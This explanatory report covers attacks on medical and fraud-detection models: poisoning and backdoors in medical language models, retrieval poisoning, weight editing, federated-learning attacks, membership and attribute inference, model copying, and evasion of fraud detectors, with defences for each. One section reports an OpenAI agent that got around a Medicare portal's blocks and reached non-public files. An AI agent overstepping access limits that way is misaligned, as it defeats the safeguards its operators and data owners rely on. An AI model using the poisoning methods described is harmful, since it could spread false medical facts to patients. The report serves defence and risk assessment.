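Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the web. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in one popular collection. Their study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that replacing one million of 100 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The misinformation made up 0.001% of the text and took 2,000 articles.

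An attacker can poison training data without access to the developer's computers. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the research team works, an attacker could hide false articles in a web page's invisible code and wait for a program that collects training text to copy them. Common medical benchmarks didn't detect the poisoned models.

The number of planted documents may matter more than their share of the training data. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a finding that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Adding more clean text is therefore not a dependable defence.

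The *Nature Medicine* team proposed checking a model's answers against a *knowledge graph*, a database of medical relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, this screening caught 91.9% of malicious content from poisoned models. A hospital would also need to know how many correct answers the screening rejects. The graph needs protection too, because developers often build such graphs from published papers. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, investigated whether an attacker could corrupt one with text written by a language model.

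Some systems look up reference material each time they answer, and an attacker can poison that material without touching the training data. The survey reports that five malicious documents per target question let one attack succeed more than 90% of the time. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a similar attack on medical systems that retrieve images as well as text, and found noticeable gains for the attacker even with a small share of poisoned items. Because the attacker needs a way to add material to the collection, a hospital can limit the risk by restricting who can add to it.

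### Altered model weights

An attacker can skip the training data and edit the finished model. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, changed about 1.1% of a language model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. The edit affects one layer, which works roughly like a lookup table:

W · k = v

W is the layer's table of weights, k represents a subject such as insulin, and v represents what the model has learned about that subject, such as that insulin treats high blood sugar. The attack adjusts W so that the same k produces a false v, with as little effect as possible on everything else.

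The researchers tested 1,025 false medical statements. The models became much more likely to complete sentences with the false fact, even when the sentences were worded differently from the one used in the attack. Their general ability to predict text didn't change. In another test, with statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam, the altered Llama-3 8B answered differently from the original model 36% of the time. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and date from 2021 to 2024, so these rates may not apply to larger, current models.

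The attacker needs an editable copy of the model and a way to get a hospital to install the edited version. Clinical researchers often share models, as *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes, so an attacker could upload the edited model under a plausible name.

### Training shared between hospitals

In *federated learning*, several hospitals train one model without pooling their records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients and sends the changes in its weights to a coordinator, who averages them:

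new model = old model + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Here uᵢ is the change from hospital i. Keeping the records at each hospital helps protect privacy but doesn't guarantee it. It also prevents the coordinator from inspecting the training data, and an attacker needs to control only one participating hospital.

When a coordinator averages changes from ten hospitals into a shared model, a hospital that wants to move the model by d can send a change of 10d, which the averaging reduces to d. If the coordinator limits the size of each hospital's change to c, a single hospital can move the model by at most c/10 in one round. It could still push in the same direction every round, so the coordinator should also compare each hospital's changes over time. An honest hospital with unusual patients will also look suspicious in that comparison.

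### Checks before each retraining

*Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists data validation, anomaly detection and more resilient training as the usual protections against poisoning. For payments and patient records, recording where the data came from is a sensible first step, because the later checks rely on that information.

**Data provenance.** For each training record, a bank or hospital should store its source, who entered it, when it was last changed and by whom, and what evidence supports its label. For example, the record should show whether a transaction was labeled "legitimate" because the customer confirmed it or because nobody complained. A hash of each approved dataset can expose later edits. Provenance records would help to find a data preparer who changed survivors' outcomes to death. They don't expose a fraudulent transaction that passed through the bank's normal payment system,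 because its recorded origin is accurate.

**Delayed use of unconfirmed labels.** The bank can leave recent payments out of training until most fraud victims have had time to complain. Suppose half of victims complain within 30 days and 90% within 90 days. Of 100 fraudulent payments that the bank accepted, 50 would still be labelled legitimate after 30 days, but only 10 after 90 days.

To keep learning about new kinds of fraud in the meantime, the bank could use confirmed frauds immediately and hold back only the unconfirmed payments. But the newest training data would then be almost all fraud, and a model could wrongly learn that a newly opened shop is a sign of fraud. The bank could address this by asking a random sample of customers to confirm recent payments, which would also give it a small set of trustworthy labels. *SAGE* (2026) proposes using verified examples to clean poisoned data.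 No delay helps if nobody reports the fraud, for instance because the account holder is a money mule who takes part in it.

**Outlier and influence tests.** An outlier test looks for records that differ from the rest, so it can miss a careful thief whose payments resemble the customer's own. Paladini and colleagues added two anomaly detectors as defences, and neither helped consistently. With one of them, the average theft past the random forest rose by 46% when the attacker knew nothing and fell by 32% when the attacker knew the features. The researchers attribute such swings to which customers the attacker happened to pick. If chance can produce differences that large, the 13% reduction for the last fraud detector in their results isn't good evidence that the defence helped.

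An influence test measures what a group of records does to the model:

influence of group G on payment x = score of x with G in the training data − score of x without G

In the invented example, suppose the first 60 payments went to the same five accounts. After the first retraining, a €350 payment scores 12.5%. If the model is retrained without the payments to those accounts, the €350 payment scores 20%, so their influence is −7.5 percentage points and someone should review them. Testing groups works better than testing single records, because one payment rarely changes a score by much. An attacker can weaken the test by spreading payments over many recipients and devices. The test also misses a backdoor unless one of the scored payments or patient records contains the trigger.

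**Comparison with a frozen earlier model.** Before each release, the bank scores the same recent payments with the new model and an older, unchanged one. Staff examine the payments that the older model would block and the new one would accept. Overall accuracy can't replace this comparison. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) warns that weaknesses can persist while ordinary performance figures look strong.

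The older model used for comparison should come from well before the last release, since a patient attacker can keep the change in each release small. But customers' habits also change, so the older the model is, the more harmless differences staff have to check. The comparison fails if someone had already poisoned the older model, and it doesn't reveal a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test records.

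### Controlling downloaded models

A hospital that uses someone else's model can't inspect most of the data it was trained on. The hospital can limit its downloads to the original developer, compare the file's hash with the one the developer published, and keep an approved copy that staff can replace only with a second person's agreement. Han and colleagues suggest a hash check, a permanent record of every update, and a review by clinicians. They acknowledge that nobody has extensively tested these measures in practice.

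A matching hash shows only that the model file is the one the developer released. The developer may have trained the model on poisoned text, and further training may not remove the effects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes research in which poisoning 0.1% of a language model's training data created backdoors that persisted through additional training.

The hospital therefore also has to test the model's answers. If an attacker altered one of the 10,000 facts that matter to the hospital, a test of 500 facts chosen at random would have a 5% chance of including it. The odds improve if pharmacists choose the questions, because they can concentrate on facts where an error would hurt patients or earn somebody money, such as maximum doses, which drugs are unsafe for children, and the preferred treatment for a common disease. They should keep some of the questions private so that a supplier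 can't prepare the model for them.

If any of these checks finds planted records, the owner has to retrain the model even after correcting the data, because the model in use has already learned from those records. The owner has to retrain on a dataset that predates the attack or on a cleaned one, and use an older model or fixed rules in the meantime. The owner can do this only if they have kept old datasets and models for at least as long as complaints and audits can take to arrive.

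## Measuring what a model or a breach reveals about patients and cardholders

Keeping old datasets and models helps an owner recover from poisoning, but it also gives a thief more to steal. Someone may expose personal data by copying the records, or by querying a model trained on them and inferring facts about the people in them. As far as anyone knows, copied records have exposed far more people. Models still need testing for leaks, because a hospital may share one with partners who have no right to see its patients' files.

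### Was this patient in the training data?

Membership inference works because a model usually fits its training records slightly better than other records. An attacker who already has a patient's record submits it to the model, and unusually high confidence suggests that the record was in the training data. To learn what level of confidence is unusual, the attacker can train similar models on other people's records and compare their confidence on records they were trained on with their confidence on records they weren't.

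Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to make this comparison. With only black-box access, they showed that models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon could be vulnerable. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, where membership alone reveals that someone was a patient.

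In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested EHRMamba2, a newer kind of model than the classifiers of a decade ago. It takes the start of a patient's coded history and generates what might come next. The model was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records, so the researchers knew which patients were in the training data. They scored 10,000 records from inside and outside that data, using up to 1,024 codes from each. Records from the training data scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

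That is reassuring about the typical patient but is weaker evidence about the most exposed patients, because a comparison of whole groups can miss a few whose records the model has memorized.

### Counting the patients an attacker can be sure of

Suppose an attack is tested on 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members. It identifies 100 members with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. It gets 100 + 9,900/2 = 5,050 answers right, an accuracy of 50.5%. Reporting only the accuracy would make the model look safe, even though 100 people have lost their privacy.

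A better report gives the *true positive rate*, the share of members that the attack identifies, at a very low *false positive rate*, the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack above identifies at least 2% of members, 20 times as many as guessing would. The test needs many non-members, because 0.1% of 5,000 non-members is only five people.

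Patients with rare diseases need a separate test. If the model exposed all 20 members with a rare disease and nobody else, the overall true positive rate would be 0.4%, but the rate for those patients would be 100%. The tester should compare them with non-members who have the same disease, because a model may give any unusual record an odd score. If there are too few of these non-members, the owner can train several copies of the model, each on a random half of the records, so that every patient is a member for some copies and a non-member for others.

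Tonekaboni and colleagues ran separate tests on patients over 85, about 5% of the data, and on diagnoses and procedures that appeared only once. They prompted the model with a patient's age and the rare code, and found two worrying cases, one of sedative dependence and one of a mild manic episode. In both, the code in the prompt already pointed strongly to the sensitive condition, so the model may have added little. A hospital counting leaks should leave out such codes.

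### Working out a gene from a dose

*Attribute inference* means working out a missing fact about someone from a model and the facts already known. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, used it to infer patients' gene variants from a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The dose depends partly on these variants. The attacker could query the model and knew the patient's stable dose and some background, such as age, height, weight and race. The attacker also knew how common each variant was and how accurate the model was.

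The attack tries each possible variant and compares the predicted dose with the real one. It weights each variant by how common it is and how closely the doses match, then picks the one with the highest weight. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Variant | Share of population | Chance of the patient's real dose with this variant | Product | Probability after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
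| G/G | 40% | 5% | 2% | 12.5% |
| A/G | 40% | 15% | 6% | 37.5% |
| A/A | 20% | 40% | 8% | 50% |

Before the attack, A/A was the least likely variant. Afterwards it is the best guess.

In the study, which used 2,644 patients for training, the attack predicted one gene with up to 58% accuracy, against 36% without the model. A model trained to predict the gene was only about five percentage points more accurate than the attack. The attack was only about four points more accurate for patients in the training data than for others. Most of the gain seems to come from the general link between the gene and the dose, so a patient who had stayed out of the study would have faced about the same risk.

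Whether that counts as a leak is debatable, since the link is also the medical knowledge that makes the model useful. A hospital can avoid the argument by reporting attack accuracy separately for patients whose records were in the training data and patients whose records were not. The difference between the two measures the privacy risk a patient takes on by being included. The accuracy for patients who were not included measures the risk that publishing the model creates for everyone whose dose an attacker can discover.

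### Records and text that a model repeats

A model that generates text or codes may reproduce parts of its training data. An attacker must be able to prompt it many times and usually needs the beginning of the passage or record. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues confirmed 604 memorised passages among 1,800 samples they selected from the output of GPT-2, an early language model. There is less evidence for medical text. Tonekaboni and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple prompts failed to recover patients' identities from a model trained on clinical notes, though more advanced attacks might succeed.

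For coded records, Tonekaboni and colleagues gave EHRMamba2 part of a patient's history, with any codes directly related to a sensitive diagnosis removed, and generated many continuations. They flagged a patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

| Sensitive diagnosis | Share of patients who had it | ROC-AUC, age only | ROC-AUC, 50 codes | Patients flagged, 50 codes | Flags that were correct |
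|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 0.62 | 0.75 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health | 6.0% | 0.60 | 0.72 | 202 | 72% |

Someone who knew only a patient's age learned almost nothing from the model, which flagged nobody. Given 50 codes from a patient's medical history, the model flagged few patients, but nearly three quarters of its mental health flags were correct. An employer or relative is unlikely to know that many codes, though a thief with stolen claims may know more.

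A model can correctly flag a condition without having memorised the patient's record. In one case the history included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. In another, a 48-year-old with a history of falls made a short visit to the emergency department, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues treat this as a failure because they consider that the record held no relevant clue, but repeated falls at 48 might well make a doctor think of alcohol.

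To test whether the model had memorized a patient or learned a general pattern, the researchers changed the patient's age and ran the model again. If a small change makes the diagnosis disappear, the model has probably memorized that patient. In the two examples they describe in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the prediction held for people of similar ages, which suggests a general pattern. A hospital with enough computing power can test this more directly by training a second model without the flagged patients. If the second model makes the same predictions, the first didn't need those patients' records to make them.

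The researchers also found that the generated histories closest to real ones were mostly short strings of routine blood tests with normal results. A history with a high similarity score can therefore reveal far less sensitive information about a patient than a single correct code for HIV.

### Copying a model through its answers

Copying a model can take remarkably few queries if it is simple and returns exact probabilities. Logistic regression with d features follows

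ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d

where p is the probability it returns, each w is a feature's weight and b is a constant. Suppose an input of all zeros returns 0.10, so b is −2.20. If raising the first feature to 1 returns 0.20, the left side becomes −1.39 and the first weight must be 0.81. One more query for each remaining feature completes the copy, so a model with 27 features needs 28 queries.

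Decision trees take more work to copy. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used 1,150 queries to a commercial service to copy a tree trained on German credit applications. The service returned a confidence score with each answer. An exact copy of a bank's detector is unlikely because the detector combines hundreds of trees, and a thief usually sees only an approval or a refusal and can't set aggregated features directly. However, Carminati and colleagues' attacker evaded detectors with a surrogate that was far from exact.

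Billing firms and payment processors legitimately send a model many cases, and they could use its answers to train a copy. To test this risk, the model's owner can train a copy on the answers one such firm receives in a month, then measure how often it agrees with the original on new cases. The owner should measure agreement on fraud cases separately, because fraud is too rare to affect the overall figure much.

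### Differential privacy in numbers

*Differential privacy* limits how much one person's data can affect the result of training. Training adds random noise, so the same data can produce different models. The procedure is *ε-differentially private* if, for any set of possible results,

probability with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give more privacy. Since a membership test is only a way of reading the result, its true positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false positive rate.

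| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 0.13% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% |
| 5 | 148 | 14.8% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit |

Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are members. With ε at 1, the attack can correctly name about three members on average while wrongly naming about 99 other people. With ε at 8 and the same false positive rate, the formula allows a true positive rate of 298%, which is no limit, and the swapped version of the rule lowers this only to 99.97%. A model with ε at 8 may still leak little in practice, but its owner has to measure the leakage because the guarantee doesn't rule it out.

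These limits hold for *pure* differential privacy. Many procedures for training neural networks provide a looser version, which adds a small number δ (delta) to the limit. A supplier should state both ε (epsilon) and δ.

It should also state what counts as one person's data. If ε is 0.1 for each payment, a customer with 18 payments in the data has a total of 1.8, which still limits the true positive rate to about 0.6%. A customer with 200 payments has a total of 20, which puts no useful limit on that rate. Similarly, a guarantee that covers one hospital visit is much weaker than one that covers all of a patient's data.

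The noise also makes predictions worse. Fredrikson and colleagues built differentially private versions of the warfarin model and simulated clinical trials with them. When ε was 1 or less, the attacker could no longer predict the gene accurately. But when ε was 5 or less, the simulated risk of death and other bad outcomes rose to as much as 1.26 times the risk under ordinary fixed starting doses. No value of ε gave both useful privacy and safe doses. Privacy still conflicts with accuracy, but these methods date from 2014 or earlier, so the size of the added risk may not apply to current ones.

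The trade-off between privacy and accuracy is sharpest for rare cases. A standard way to publish a count privately is to add noise with an average size of 1/ε, where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. With ε at 0.1, the count is off by 10 on average. That is an error of 0.1% for a diagnosis shared by 10,000 patients, but 50% for one shared by 20. Private training of a neural network has a similar effect, because it limits how far each person's data can move the weights and then adds noise larger than the combined effect of 20 people. The model is therefore likely to lose the most accuracy for patients with rare diagnoses, who also most need privacy.

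Fraud is rare too. Suppose 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent. If adding privacy protection to a detector reduces the number of frauds it catches from 80 to 50, with the same number of false alarms, its accuracy falls by only 0.03 percentage points. A buyer should therefore ask for recall and precision on each rare class, with and without the privacy protection.

### Training together without pooling records

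Federated learning can give a model more examples of rare cases, because it learns from the records of several banks or hospitals. In a trial during the pandemic, 20 institutions trained a model called EXAM on chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory results to predict how much oxygen patients with COVID-19 symptoms would need. Dayan, Roth and colleagues (2021) report in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* that the shared model's average ROC-AUC was above 0.92, an average improvement of 16% over models that each institution trained on its own data. These accuracy gains are not evidence that the shared updates revealed nothing about patients.

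A single model update can reveal a patient's record exactly. When logistic regression is trained on one patient, each feature's weight changes by k times the feature's value and the constant changes by k, where k depends on the size of the error. Suppose a hospital sends changes of 1.42 for age, 0.778 for temperature and 0.02 for the constant. Dividing the first two by the third gives an age of 71 and a temperature of 38.9°C. If the update covers 100 patients, the same division gives only a weighted average of their values. Updates from larger networks are harder to reverse, but a hospital should still avoid sending updates computed from a handful of patients.

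*Secure aggregation* hides each hospital's update from the coordinator. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the random numbers cancel when the coordinator sums the updates.

| Hospital | Real update | Secret numbers | What the coordinator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +40 +10 | 55 |
| B | 2 | −40 +25 | −13 |
| C | 8 | −25 −10 | −27 |
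| Sum | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The coordinator learns the sum but not each hospital's update. Real systems draw the secret numbers from a huge range. If only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own update from the sum and recover the other's. In a larger group, all the hospitals but one can work together to recover the remaining hospital's update in the same way. Secure aggregation also doesn't stop the finished model from memorising patient data, so the model needs the same leakage tests as any other.

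Secure aggregation also makes poisoning harder to detect, because the coordinator can't see each hospital's updates. Cryptographic proofs can show that an update is within a size limit without revealing it, but they don't show whether it is poisoned. A group whose members trust the coordinator more than they trust each other may do better without secure aggregation.

### The attack on Change Healthcare

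Few thieves would query a model for personal data if they could steal the records directly. Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, passes claims, prescriptions and payments between American healthcare providers and insurers. It handles 15 billion transactions a year and touches one in three patient records, according to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*.

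Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, told the US Senate that criminals entered the company's systems on 12 February 2024, using stolen login details on a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. They moved through the systems, copied data and released ransomware nine days after entering. The HIPAA Journal's *Nebraska AG's Lawsuit Against Change Healthcare Survives Motion to Dismiss* gives other dates for the entry, including 11 February in Nebraska's lawsuit. Nebraska alleges that the login belonged to a low-level customer support employee and had appeared in a Telegram group for trading stolen credentials. It also alleges that the backups were not isolated from the main system, so the intruder could disable both.

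UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, as The Record's *UnitedHealth CEO confirms company paid $22 million ransom in heated Senate hearing* reports, but the payment did not secure the data. According to the HIPAA Journal, the BlackCat group kept the money and shut down without paying the partner who had carried out the attack. That partner still had a copy of the data and took it to another group, which demanded a second ransom that UnitedHealth did not pay.

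The count of people affected by the Change Healthcare breach rose from a placeholder of 500 to 100 million, then 190 million. *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites a company spokesperson for the final total of about 192.7 million. That total may be slightly too high, because some duplicates could not be removed when names were spelled differently. The stolen data included Social Security numbers and health, insurance and billing information. The company told SecurityWeek in early 2025 that it had seen no databases of full electronic medical records in the data and knew of no misuse. This is weak evidence that no misuse occurred, since a bank or insurer that finds a fraud can seldom tell which breach supplied the details.

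The attack also stopped payments. In the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances* (2024), a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals in March 2024, 94% reported a financial impact and 82% reported an impact on cash flow. Nearly 60% of the hospitals with cash-flow problems put the effect at $1 million a day or more. Three quarters of all respondents reported direct effects on patient care, such as delayed authorisations for treatment.

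State figures suggest that the typical loss may have been smaller than the national survey indicated, since the worst-hit hospitals may have been more likely to respond to it. Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial losses for hospitals stemming from Change attack* reports an expected monthly impact of $1.3 billion for 106 Florida hospitals, or about $400,000 a day each. Much of this money was delayed rather than lost, but hospitals still had to pay staff and suppliers. UnitedHealth lent providers about $9 billion without interest, and the HIPAA Journal reports that some providers could not file claims for eight months.

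Most systems were working again by late April 2024 (AAFP, *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage*, 2024), but doctors' practices still feel the effects, according to a June 2026 update. The attack cost UnitedHealth $3.1 billion in 2024, up from a first estimate of $1.6 billion (Healthcare Dive, 2025). The $3.1 billion is about 140 times the ransom, or about $16 per person affected, and excludes the hospitals' own costs.

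The experiments on models revealed far less about patients than the breach at Change Healthcare did. Tonekaboni and colleagues needed 50 codes from a patient's history to predict a mental health diagnosis, and even then flagged only 202 patients, while the intruders at Change Healthcare used one password to take data on more than half the population of the United States. A hospital that has not secured its remote logins should do that before it spends money on differential privacy.

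A breach can also make a model leak more. The warfarin attack needs the patient's dose, and the attack on EHRMamba2 needs past codes. Stolen records could supply both. Tests of leakage from a clinical-record model should therefore include an attacker who already has the patient's insurance claims.

### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

An intruder can breach a health data system without seeking patients' data. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics refused some of its requests. The agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance programme, but researchers normally use this portal for aggregated data.

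OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The information consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The government said that personal Medicare details did not appear to be affected and called the impact relatively minor. A forensic investigation was still under way when they made these statements in September 2026.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the intrusion. The government's own systems had missed it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why. The portal was an old system, and the government plans to move its data to a better-protected one.

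For hospitals and insurers, the case adds a kind of intruder missing from the usual list of criminals. The agent did not plan to sell anything, so the value of the data would not have predicted the attack. Old systems that hold seemingly harmless statistics also need access controls, especially if some unpublished tables contain small counts, because a table that shows one patient with a rare disease in a small town is effectively a patient record.

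### How a stolen history helps a thief imitate a customer

The type of fraud a breach makes easier depends on the data exposed. Cyprus Mail lists a breach at Origin Energy, an Australian utility, that exposed the card and bank details of about 900,000 people in 2026. A thief can use such details to attempt a payment. The same list includes the 2022 theft of health claims data on 9.7 million people from the insurer Medibank. A person's claims history can help a criminal make a false claim look normal.

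The invented cardholder introduced at the start made 18 payments averaging €40 in 30 days. A thief who has only the card details tries to spend €900 at a new shop and triggers several warning signs. A thief who also has the payment history can make ten payments of €60 at a supermarket where the cardholder often shops, each only €20 above the average. The thief still can't hide the totals, since the number of payments rises from 18 to 28 and monthly spending from €720 to €1,320.

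False medical claims may leave even less of a trace. A bill for glucose test strips looks ordinary if the patient's stolen record shows diabetes, and the insurer pays without the patient having to do anything. Stolen diagnoses stay useful to criminals for years because they can't be replaced, whereas a bank can replace a stolen card number within days.

Carminati and colleagues gave even their weakest attacker a month of the victim's payment history, so their results don't show how much the history helped. A bank can measure this by running its evasion test twice on the same customers, once with an attacker who has only card details and once with an attacker who also has a month of history. If the evasion rate rises from, say, 20% to 45%, the bank knows that customers whose history was leaked need closer checks, even after it has replaced their cards.

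## Choosing defences and counting their cost

A bank can make evasion harder by applying closer checks to customers whose history has leaked, retraining its detector, limiting what thieves can learn from the detector or sending more payments to investigators. Each of these costs money even when nobody attacks, because the bank misses more ordinary fraud, refuses more honest customers or pays more staff. A defence is worth having only if it saves more than this during attacks.

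### Features that are hard to change

A bank can base its decisions on facts the thief can't control. Lunghi and colleagues measured how much this helps against FRAUD-RLA, the program that learns from each refusal, by varying which parts of the payment history it couldn't control. The table shows the share of the first 4,000 simulated frauds that each detector accepted.

| History out of the attacker's control | Random forest | Neural network |
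|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 89% |
| The card's | 74% | 92% |
| The merchant terminal's | 53% | 91% |
| Both | 28% | 97% |

The card's history alone hardly protected the random forest, but the two histories together cut the attack's success rate to 28%. The neural network had the same features but gained nothing from them. A feature that a thief can't change therefore helps only if the model gives it enough weight.

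The strictest version of this defence removes every feature that the attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues use it as a benchmark because none of the changes being tested can affect such a model. Removing the features barely reduced accuracy, from 77.5% to 77.3%, for a model that detects automated Twitter accounts. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on the IEEE-CIS payment data, where the attacker could change the card type, email domain and device. For home loans, where the attacker could change 28 of 33 features, it fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, compared with about 50% for guessing. A more complicated defence is worth using only if it beats these figures.

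Removing only some of the features that are easy for a criminal to change may achieve very little. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of model on 11,055 websites, some of which imitated genuine ones to steal passwords. They rated the effort of a change at one unit if a criminal could make it within a day and four if it took several weeks, such as building up traffic. The models were 92.7% to 96.5% accurate, yet the easiest successful disguise took a median of two units of effort against each of them.

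Allagan and colleagues then kept only eight features, most of them expensive to change. The accuracy of boosted trees fell from 96.5% to 90.4%, and the median cost stayed at two units. These features still included the site's security certificate, which a criminal can get free within a day. Between 17% and 19% of the phishing sites became impossible to disguise from the tree-based models only when the researchers also assumed that the attacker had no time to make the expensive changes.

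If at least half of the detected sites can escape through one change that costs c, the median cost of evasion can't exceed c. Allagan and colleagues conclude that the features matter more than the type of model. That holds for the four models they tested, but they trained all four in the ordinary way. Adversarial training is a way to produce a model that gives the certificate less weight, and such a model might not let those sites escape through a single low-cost change.

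### Training on altered payments

Adversarial training is the most common defence in the research on tabular data, and appears in 18 of the studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed. It looks for the model parameters θ that make this quantity as small as possible, on average over the training records:

max J(θ, x*, y), over every altered record x* that the attacker could submit

In each round of adversarial training, a simulated attacker finds altered frauds that the current model misses, and training then adjusts the model to catch them. The attacker has to search again in the next round because the model has changed.

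When a payment record is altered, any aggregated features calculated from it must also be updated. Suppose a card's spending over the past hour is €1,200, including the present payment of €100. If the thief lowers that payment to €50, the total has to become €1,150. Melo, Romano and colleagues (2023) built this recalculation into training in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*. Most of them worked for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection.

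The totals are easy to update when a payment's amount changes. But changing a payment's time alters which payments fall within the hour, and recounting them for every trial would take too long, so Melo and colleagues estimated the new totals. They used hourly averages for busy merchants and small prediction models for groups with few payments, and discarded the features they couldn't estimate well.

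They tested the method on about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent, with a boosted-tree detector. Fraud experts helped them score each change by how much it would burden an attacker. A new internet address scored 3 points, a new amount up to 26, and a completely different card 49. All the changes at their maximum added up to 100 points. They measured the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 1%, because a bank can't handle more alerts than that.

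Moderate attacks cut the ordinary detector's score by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones made it no better than random guessing. The attacks affected the hardened detectors much less. On unaltered payments, the hardened detectors scored 4% to 7% lower than the ordinary detector, with the largest drop for those trained against the strongest attacks. During tuning, the drop for the chosen setting was only about 1%, so a bank should measure the drop on payments made after those it used to choose its settings.

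Training against a stronger attacker didn't always make a detector more robust. Detectors trained against attackers with budgets of 65 and 82 points were about equally robust, partly because both budgets allow the same kinds of change. A detector trained against a budget of only 30 points, which is too small for an attacker to change cards, resisted small changes better than either. A bank that finds from its records that thieves vary the amounts on one card may therefore do better training with the smaller budget.

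Melo and colleagues searched for new attacks on each hardened detector instead of replaying the old ones, which makes the result more credible. But the simulated attacker alters one payment at a time and can make only the kinds of change the researchers listed. The experiment doesn't show how well a hardened detector would catch a thief who spends two weeks building up a payment history.

### Protecting the frauds that are worth most

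Kireev and colleagues trained models against the two attackers they had defined, one with a fixed budget and one who weighs cost against gain. Searching for one realistic altered record can take thousands of queries to the model, which is too slow for training. They therefore let the simulated attacker use impossible mixtures, such as a device that is half Android phone and half iPhone, and set their cost no higher than that of real changes. This allows a fast gradient method and still covers every change a real attacker could afford. Boosted trees don't provide the gradient this method needs, so a bank can't apply it to them directly.

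When the defence assumed the same attacker budget for every record, it worked against attackers with a fixed budget, who made money only if they spent more than the defender had assumed. Attackers who sought profit were harder to stop. The defence helped on payments but made little difference on home loans, and with a budget of $4,000 it raised attackers' average profit.

The thief in the earlier example would spend up to $150 to disguise a $200 fraud but only $10 to disguise a $60 one. A model trained to resist $80 of disguise on both has $70 more protection than it needs against the small fraud, and leaves the large one open to anyone who will spend $81. The extra protection also makes fraud harder to detect, because a model that learns to ignore a feature that is cheap to change can no longer use it to recognise fraud.

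The higher profit may be partly due to how Kireev and colleagues measured it. They report the average profit per successful attack, which rises if a defence stops only small frauds, even when the total stolen falls, so a bank should measure the total stolen instead.

Setting each record's budget by its value worked better. On home loans, even the loosest setting cut the attack's success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy. Value-based training also protected about as well as uniform training against attackers with a fixed budget, so it is the safer choice for a bank that doesn't know which kind of attacker it faces.

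### Clipping, ensembles and a recent comparison

Zeng and colleagues compared three defences in FraudBench: adversarial training, clipping and an ensemble. They applied the first two to the neural network, and the ensemble combined the neural network with logistic regression and boosted trees. The table gives the PR-AUC. On the first three datasets, the attack stayed within the data rules and changed only fields that the attacker controls.

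| Data | Network, no attack | Network, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked | Clipping, attacked | Ensemble, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS payments | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov simulated payments | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| Card payments from 2013 | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

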